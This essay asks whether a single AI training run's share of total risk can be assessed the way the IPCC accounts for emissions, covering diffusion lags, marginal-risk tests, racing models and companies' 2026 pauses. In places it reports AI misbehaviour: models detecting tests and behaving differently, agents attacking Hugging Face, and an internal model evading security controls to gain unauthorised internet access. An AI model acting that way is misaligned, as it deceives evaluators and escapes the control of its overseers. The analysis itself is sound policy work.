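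Risk also can't be totalled by adding up operations, as warming can by adding up tonnes of emissions. Ten mines that each cause 10 million tonnes of emissions warm the planet as much as one mine that causes 100 million. Ten training runs of 10^25 operations use as much computing power as one run of 10^26, but the single run will probably produce a more capable model than any of the ten. The ten runs give ten chances for something to go wrong, though, so either could be riskier. No known multiplier converts operations into a probability of harm the way the IPCC's figure converts tonnes into warming.

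Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend using computing power only as an initial filter, to identify the models that deserve closer scrutiny. It is good enough for that purpose because the filter only has to catch the large runs, without measuring how dangerous they are.

### Who could supply the total?

The IPCC gave governments and judges a common account of the total that each emitter adds to. Two bodies now do something similar for AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) synthesises the evidence on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. It belongs to a series commissioned by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, while 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The report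 makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

The General Assembly created the other body, the UN's Panel, in August 2025 to document scientific consensus and disagreement. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. In contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the trade-off between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence to be credible. The Panel has that freedom, but a government that dislikes its conclusions can more easily say that it never agreed to them.

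The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also covers only non-military uses of AI, so even a complete assessment would cover only part of the total risk. The Panel's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, begins its work, and its next annual report will inform a UN dialogue in New York in May 2027. In the September brief, the Panel did not predict a severe loss of control over AI, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

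Neither body has the kind of data that the IPCC works with. A government can estimate a power station's emissions from the fuel the station burns, but the Panel's preliminary report found that government experts mostly receive the AI test results that developers choose to share. Koessler and her colleagues add that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold intelligence about the people who might misuse them. There have also been few incidents from which to estimate probabilities, so assessors rely heavily on expert judgement.

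Test results may be misleading because, according to the Panel, some models may detect a test and perform differently. If models from several developers do this, the studies of their runs will all understate the risk, and adding up the results would not cancel out the errors.

Experts therefore disagree a great deal about the risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, said that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Later that month, several members of the UN Panel warned against such language, The Straits Times reported in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joëlle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that investing in fear was not very helpful. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, distinguished what scientists know from what they can only extrapolate from it, and said that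 experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

Researchers disagree about which harms belong in the total. Kasirzadeh recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the danger of extinction, said in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, who is known for her work on AI's ethical risks. He did not consider hers "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, the two sets of concerns are harder to separate than Hinton supposed.

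Uncertainty about one run's risk compounds uncertainty about how far the runs share their flaws. For 20 runs, with invented probabilities:

| Chance of disaster from each run | Total if the runs are independent | Total if they share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 64 per cent | 5 per cent |

The totals range from 0.05 to 64 per cent, a factor of more than a thousand, whereas the IPCC's likely range for the warming from a given quantity of carbon dioxide spans a factor of a little over two.

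### How much risk is too much?

A permit authority can do little with a total without a limit to compare it with. Climate assessors can use the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit, but governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI.

Other industries do have limits. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. These limits would be hard to transfer to AI because industries and countries differ so much in the risk they accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, so a regulator could find precedents for very different limits.

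A limit for each nuclear plant also works partly because few people live close to several plants. The American rule on individual risk considers people within a mile of the plant. But a cyberattack can reach any computer connected to the internet, which is why Koessler and her colleagues think that a risk limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. Everyone is then exposed to the risk from every run, so a limit on each run no longer limits anyone's total risk.

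Koessler and her colleagues propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, a system must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The company would then work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit, and rely mainly on tests for those abilities when deciding whether to go ahead. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limit. They advise against relying on risk estimates alone for now, because the estimates are unreliable and a strict limit would encourage companies to produce low ones.

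This approach would make each company's decisions more consistent, but it would not by itself cap total risk. If the limit were half a percentage point for each decision, 20 developers could each use the full amount. Someone would have to set a combined limit for all developers and divide it among them.

Koessler and her colleagues give an example of such a division from American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. A launch company can now shift risk between the three. Dividing a limit between rival AI developers would be harder, because each would want the largest share.

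The period over which risk is counted also matters. A ceiling of 1 per cent a year would allow a total risk of about 40 per cent over 50 years. Counting only harm that occurs within 12 months might suit the business cycle, but Koessler and her colleagues point out that someone who used a model to develop a biological weapon might need several years, so the harm would not be counted.

Developers would also need a common baseline, because increases in risk measured from different starting points can't be added together. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and her colleagues prefer to measure the increase in risk that a model causes, but they find it unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' present or expected systems. If it does, each company may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*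 (2026) found that developers still use different baselines, including human performance, and that they mostly express acceptable risk as a level of capability, whereas the nuclear industry uses a probability.

In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This would give states a way to respond to one model that crossed a threshold, but 20 models that each stopped just short of it would not trigger a meeting, however large their combined risk.

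## Can a training run's contribution to the spread of AI capabilities be assessed?

Much of the harm from a training run, like most of the emissions from an oil field, may occur only after the product has reached other people. Assessors can estimate an oil field's downstream emissions because customers will burn each barrel once. The spread of an AI capability is harder to estimate because it can reach people by several routes and they can copy it without using it up. An assessor can still ask how much sooner the run would make a dangerous capability available to people who face no safeguards.

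### How a capability spreads

Suppose a training run produces the first model that can break into a hospital's computers without expert help. Others can get this ability most easily if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can then recall them. Hosting websites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but determined users can find copies elsewhere. Few people need the skill to remove the model's safeguards, because one professional team can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

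Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, a rival can use distillation, training a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student may not learn everything. In tests by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap, which is plausible because a student has little attack code to imitate if its teacher refuses to write it.

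Developers also publish papers about their methods, and researchers who change jobs take their experience with them. Both can save a rival months of failed experiments. Even a developer that publishes nothing and loses no staff shows that a capability is achievable when it announces a model, which may persuade rivals and their investors to fund similar work. These effects are hard to measure because companies rarely disclose which ideas they borrowed.

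Theft of a frontier model's weights would spread its capabilities fastest, since the thief would have the model itself and no company would be monitoring its use. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and say that some of the necessary security measures would take years.

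Finally, the cost of reaching a given capability falls, so developers who could not afford to be first can reach it later. Estimates of how fast it falls vary widely. Data from the research organisation Epoch AI show that DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in December 2024 than GPT-4 had in March 2023, with about a sixth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher in January 2026 than Grok 4 had in July 2025, with about one eighty-fifth of the compute. These figures can't both describe one steady trend. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and a company with plenty of chips may not have tried to limit the compute it used.

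The prices of using models are just as inconsistent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both could solve reliably. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, cost $6.12 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, about 2.5 times as much. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. AISI used advertised prices, which also depend on each company's target profit.

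A developer decides whether to publish its model weights and methods, and it can improve its security. It has little control over rivals' costs or what they conclude from its success. An assessor could therefore ask the developer for commitments on publication and security, but would have to forecast rivals' costs and conclusions.

### How far behind are the open models?

The best evidence on how fast capabilities spread is the lag between closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and open-weight models with similar abilities. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model,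 then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

The word "significantly" makes a large difference to the average lag. The scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from resampled test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Requiring it to have the higher estimated score would have given an average lag of six months.

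In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on a more directly dangerous capability, hacking. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and they also had to attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

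| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026, short tasks | Hacking | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, 2026, simulated networks | Hacking | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |

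Epoch AI's figures suggest that the gap has widened slightly, while AISI's suggest that the gap in hacking has narrowed. Both could be right, since they measure different abilities. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 was the strongest open model so far, but its results in the later joint test fit that warning.

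*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a longer estimate of 6 to 12 months, citing research from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI thinks its own method may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models. A capability may therefore exist inside a company for some time before the measured lag begins.

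An assessor can reasonably assume that a capability will appear in an open model four months to a year after a closed model first shows it. AISI calls this interval a preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

### Months brought forward

A lag of four months does not show how much the first run contributed. Open developers might have copied the first model and otherwise needed another three years, or they might have been about to succeed anyway. To separate these cases, an assessor has to estimate when the capability would become openly available with the run and when it would without it. The difference is the number of months the run brings forward, and the added harm follows from it:

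added incidents = incidents a year × months brought forward ÷ 12

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain hacking ability would cause two serious incidents a year once openly available, and that a training run makes it openly available three months earlier. The run adds 2 × 3 ÷ 12 = 0.5 incidents. If a rival was one month behind, and its model would have spread in the same way, the run makes the ability available only one month earlier and adds about 0.17.

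This lets an official check the substitution argument, that a rival would build the same model anyway. The developer has to say how far behind the rival is and give evidence. In this example, a rival one month behind reduces the contribution by two-thirds.

The measure still has the problem that the official at the lake faced. Suppose developers A, B and C are close to the same capability. If A goes ahead, the capability spreads on a certain date. It would spread one month later if only B went ahead, three months later if only C did, and 12 months later if none did. Refusing A alone therefore delays the spread by one month, and refusing B or C alone doesn't delay it at all. Yet refusing all three delays it by 12 months and prevents two incidents.

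One way to avoid leaving most of the harm unattributed is to divide it among the three. Any of them alone would have brought the capability forward by at least nine months, so they share those nine months equally. Only A or B would have brought it forward by a further two months, so A and B share those two months equally. The last month is due to A alone.

| Developer | Months lost if only this run stops | Months under the sharing rule | Incidents under the sharing rule |
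|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 12 | 2 |

The sharing rule is a convention, and stopping A alone would still gain only one month. But the rule prevents B and C from claiming that they contributed nothing. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in injury law. A worker was exposed to asbestos in five mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each company can truthfully say that he would have become ill even without its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable.

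The formula also assumes that incidents occur at a steady rate, but the harm from an open model arriving a few months earlier can depend on when it arrives. Suppose defenders need six months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. If a training run brings the open model's arrival forward from seven months to four, attackers have it for two months before the repairs are complete. If the run brings it forward from 12 months to nine, the repairs are still finished first.

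The hardest thing to estimate is when the capabilities would have spread without the run. According to Williams and colleagues, companies often lack the information to judge how capable a competitor's model is, so a developer's claim about a rival's progress may be little better than a guess. A regulator that received the training plans of every developer in its country could make a better estimate, though it would still have to guess about foreign developers.

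### The marginal-risk test

Many developers instead apply the marginal-risk test, an easier assessment that considers only what a model would add to the risks existing tools already create. The usual source for the test is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies, such as web search.

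Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An assessor worried about scam emails would specify the threat, work out how many such scams happen without open models, and examine existing defences, such as spam filters. She would then present evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk the open model adds, judge how hard it is to defend against, and state her assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including scams and biological weapons, and found that in most cases past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk.

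The test is useful against vague fears, but its result depends on the baseline. Suppose a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 0.2 incidents a year to the risk from existing models. Twenty releases that each add 0.1 would all pass, because each becomes part of the baseline for the next, but together they would add two incidents a year.

A percentage limit is worse. If each release may be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk can reach about 2.6 times the original after 10 releases and nearly 11 times after 25. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. The warning applies particularly to open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. Koessler and colleagues want limits on marginal risk to be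 expressed in absolute terms, pointing out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Some companies' safety policies let them loosen their safeguards when a rival does, which can raise the post-AI baseline further.

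### What defenders of the test say

Defenders of the test have good arguments. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors but think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, but an assessor can often tell whether one model helps an attacker more than another. The test also keeps restrictions proportionate. If a model offers criminals nothing they cannot already get, banning it deprives everyone else of its benefits and prevents little harm.

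Defenders of the test can also say that the shifting baseline is a fault in how people apply it. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, recommends first setting a stable limit on tolerable risk and then comparing marginal risk with that limit. It adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to fix the baseline by estimating the risk of a scenario without language models, mainly from historical rates and expert judgement, and then estimating how much using the models adds.

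A fixed baseline stops the drift. In the example with a limit of 0.2 incidents, the third release would take the total to 0.3 and fail. But the third release is no more dangerous than the first two, and refusing it would prevent only 0.1 incidents a year. As with the workshops on the lake, the outcome would depend on who applied first. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to use over time, because nobody can observe what crime would be like today if language models had never existed.

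Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This works well for a railway signalling system, for example, because the new system usually replaces the old one. But people can keep their copies of older open-weight models when a new one is released, and attackers may be able to combine the old and new models.

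A study should therefore give two figures, as for a coal mine whose coal other producers might replace. The regulator can use the total risk, measured against a fixed baseline, to judge whether the situation is acceptable, and the number of months by which the run brings forward the spread of capabilities to judge what stopping that run would achieve. A regulator with only the second figure could approve every run even as the total risk became unacceptable.

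### When diffusion reduces harm

The spread of a capability also has benefits, so an assessor who counts only the attacks will overstate the net harm. Open-weight models let people with little money adapt AI to their languages and work, and let hospitals use it without sending patients' records to another company. They also let researchers examine a model's internal workings, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's.

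Security teams can also run open models on their own computers to find flaws and respond to attacks. Suppose the hacking ability that causes two incidents a year also lets defenders prevent 1.5. The net harm is then 0.5 incidents a year, so bringing the ability forward by three months adds about 0.13 incidents instead of 0.5. If defenders could prevent three incidents a year, earlier diffusion would reduce the total. The outcome depends on whether defenders adopt the tools as quickly as attackers do, and small hospitals may well be slower than criminal gangs.

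Tse and colleagues defend open release, and have some interest in doing so, since several of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. But they accept that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the trend has changed the right threshold for release. They describe a compromise that Z.AI used for GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the company gave wider access through its own servers, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gives defenders some time to prepare before the weights are public.

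### What can change before the run

Although most of these decisions come after training, a regulator that assessed only the release would act too late to prevent theft or to stop rivals from learning that the capability is possible. Some of the best protections also have to be in place before training starts. If the developer removes dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, from the training data, the model may never learn to use it, and removing safeguards alone would not give the model that ability.

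Bengio and colleagues report evidence that this filtering can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. A user can still supply the missing information to the finished model. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to estimate in advance how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, since evidence shows that this gap grows with model size.

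An assessment before a training run can be useful even if it only roughly estimates how many months sooner the run would cause AI capabilities to spread. Like the individual studies that the ICJ wanted for large emitting projects, it can reveal ways to reduce the harm, such as cleaner data, better security and a plan for who gets the model first.

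## Can a training run's contribution to racing be assessed?

A training run can add to racing only by influencing other people's decisions, whereas carbon dioxide from a coal mine warms the planet whether or not anyone knows about the mine. A secret run can't make a rival hurry, but an announced one might, even if the company later cancels it. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because a rival could respond to a careful run by taking more care itself.

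### Risk that a rival adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A plans a training run with a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to a disaster. Developer B is preparing its own model, with a risk of 0.5 per cent. When B hears about A's run, it cuts its testing from 12 weeks to six to avoid launching second, and its model's risk rises to 0.8 per cent.

Without A's run, the total risk is 0.5 per cent. With it, the total is about 1 per cent if the two risks are independent. A's run has therefore added about 0.5 percentage points:

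contribution = own risk + rise in rivals' risk = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

An isolated study of A's run would report 0.2 points and miss the other 0.3. A study of B's run would report 0.8 per cent but not show that 0.3 points of it were a reaction to A.

A's assessed contribution depends heavily on how the assessor expects rivals to react. If B has only an even chance of cutting its testing, the expected rise in B's risk is 0.15 points and A's contribution is 0.35. If four rivals like B all react, A's contribution is 1.4 points, seven times its own risk.

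### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offered an early and influential model of why B might behave like this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk of disaster). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

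Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster, which leaves every team with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and the other teams receive 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and finds losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

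Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − g, so it can expect slightly less than s − g from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is greater than g ÷ e. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore afford no more than:

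leader's safety = g ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With e at 1 and a gap of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the rival then carries out a training run that narrows the gap to 0.4, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. The rival still loses and its model never harms anyone, so assessing its run in isolation would reveal no problem, even though the run raised the risk by 20 percentage points.

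The formula also gives the average risk for different numbers of teams. If chance places each team's capability somewhere between 0 and 1, the results are:

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster when e is 1 | Chance of disaster when e is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 5 | 83 per cent | 67 per cent |

In the model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer in capability. These percentages are not forecasts, since the model puts capability and safety on the same arbitrary scale. *Racing to the precipice* concludes more generally that more teams and more enmity can raise the danger, particularly if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other.

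### What later work changes

The model's results depend on who would suffer from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race over many rounds in which careful developers spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed, while careless ones skip the precautions and move faster. The risk falls only on the careless developer, which gives it a selfish reason to take care. That fits a company whose faulty product would ruin its own business. For an engineered pandemic, it is more realistic to assume that a disaster would hit everyone.

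*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts its model, in which companies race however large the possible catastrophe, with standard investment theory, which predicts that a company facing a large possible loss will wait. Suppose a company believes that its rival will go ahead anyway, with a 10 per cent chance of destroying both of them. If going first carries the same 10 per cent chance, the company faces the same risk whichever option it chooses, so only the profit from being first affects its decision. The argument weakens if the company's restraint would lower the risk, for example because its rival would then take more time.

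Other models suggest the opposite. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In their model, the race can go on for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, whereas in the 2013 model secrecy makes the race safer. This is probably because the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once. Firms that can watch each other over time can each slow down on condition that the other does, which secrecy would prevent.

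The two models therefore imply opposite conclusions about whether a developer should publish its test results before a run.

Racing is also only one reason a company might be careless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to win from companies' preference for earlier profits and from the risk they impose on others. An impatient company might cut its testing even if it had no rival. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, but they don't usually skimp on safety to get there. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes this mainly to regulation, liability and market forces, which make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. B's reaction to A's run therefore depends on the law that applies to B as well as on the run itself.

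Experiments with people show that such reactions occur, at least in games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one game, designed by Domingos and Han, in which two companies race. In each round, a player who chooses "Safe" advances by 1 and a player who chooses "Unsafe" by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Each unsafe choice raises the player's chance of losing everything at the end.

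In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose "Unsafe". The experiment shows that competition can drive risky choices, but not how much testing a real company would cut, given its lawyers, regulators and reputation.

The experiment also complicates a conclusion that a leading developer might draw from Armstrong and his colleagues, that extending its lead makes the world safer. In their model, a wide gap lets the leader take more precautions, and the losers' recklessness doesn't matter. In reality, a developer in third place could also cause a disaster, and the experiment suggests that falling further behind would make it less careful.

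### What the companies' own policies reveal

Assessors don't have to rely on games, because some developers have stated how their rivals' conduct affects their own safeguards.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, regardless of what its rivals did, if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The rewritten policy ties a pause to the company's lead, so Anthropic no longer promises to stop when a competitor is close behind. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations that it can't commit to following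 alone.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The company was preparing for a race to the bottom it expected, which suggests that a rival's run can affect a developer's commitments before it takes place. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

An Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defended it by arguing that the company could always revise its policy, and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the policy replied that the old text had clearly presented an unconditional commitment, so making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter's point matters more to an assessor, because developer B's run affects whether developer A pauses only if A's promise is conditional.

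OpenAI's condition is narrower. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

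The check on overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a second model may add little to the danger if the rival's unprotected model is already available. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards and truthfully report no meaningful increase in risk. The marginal-risk test has the same problem. The last condition does limit the reduction, since OpenAI's safeguards could fall towards the rival's level but not below it.

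Google DeepMind's position is less explicit. When it announced a revision of its framework, its researchers wrote that security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them, according to the iTnews article *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. On that view, one company's security achieves little alone. This could become a reason for Google to do less, but an assessor can't infer from it when Google would.

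Published clauses like OpenAI's are unusually good evidence because a company wrote them before the event. They show what a developer is prepared to do, but not how likely it is to do it.

### The pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so some of the people under this pressure also decide how fast their companies go.

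They disagreed about the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis.

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed that developers give independent evaluators permanent access to their work, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

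Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but left limits on speed to agreements with others. This is consistent with a worry about losing its lead, since outside evaluators need not slow training much. Amodei also noted that some forms of co-ordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

The four biggest AI companies responded within nine hours by endorsing slower development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

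Some companies did slow down alone:

| When | What the company did | What it gave as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | Testing more capable models internally carried growing risks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models | An internal model had evaded security controls and gained unauthorised internet access |
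| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January | Better security and alignment, with no specific incident |

These pauses disprove the simplest claim, that competition makes it impossible for any developer to slow down alone. They are weaker evidence that one developer's restraint leads others to slow down, since OpenAI's pauses followed its own problems, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August pause with Meta's acceleration.

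OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on 30 November, the same day Anthropic announced its delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but publishing an essay is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a training run.

The November delay was also partial. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which made up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

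Launch dates are easier to observe but harder to interpret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. The post interprets this as a sign that the company delays what outsiders can't see while selling on schedule. But companies plan launches well in advance, and investors, customers or the completion of a product may explain a date better than a rival does.

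### "If we stop, others will not"

Coal companies told judges that other mines would replace theirs, and courts asked for evidence. AI developers make a similar argument. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

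The factual part of the argument is plausible. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei thinks American developers are usually at most a few months apart and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than a year. If one leading developer stopped for good, another would probably reach the same capability within months. But bringing a capability forward by a few months is also a contribution, as it was for the spread of capabilities. Amodei thinks slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

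The argument that stopping one run changes nothing also conflicts with developers' claim that competition forces them to hurry. If competition has that effect, developers react to each other, and a company can't easily claim that its own run has no effect on its rivals. Its restraint should make them less hurried. If rivals didn't react, the run would add only its own risk, but there would be no race for it to make worse.

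A developer in fifth place can consistently make both arguments, because it has to chase the leader while the leader ignores it. The leader would find them much harder to combine. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for a slower pace in September was leading the race at the time.

States are a harder case. The reactions of Trump and Xi suggest that one government slowing its developers would not lead another to do the same. An assessor in a small country could reasonably assume that its decision about one run would not change American or Chinese policy.

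### Can a contribution be negative?

Developers also claim, more ambitiously, that a cautious company at the frontier lowers the total risk. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's founding idea was to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and may copy its practices to attract the same employees. Amodei asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

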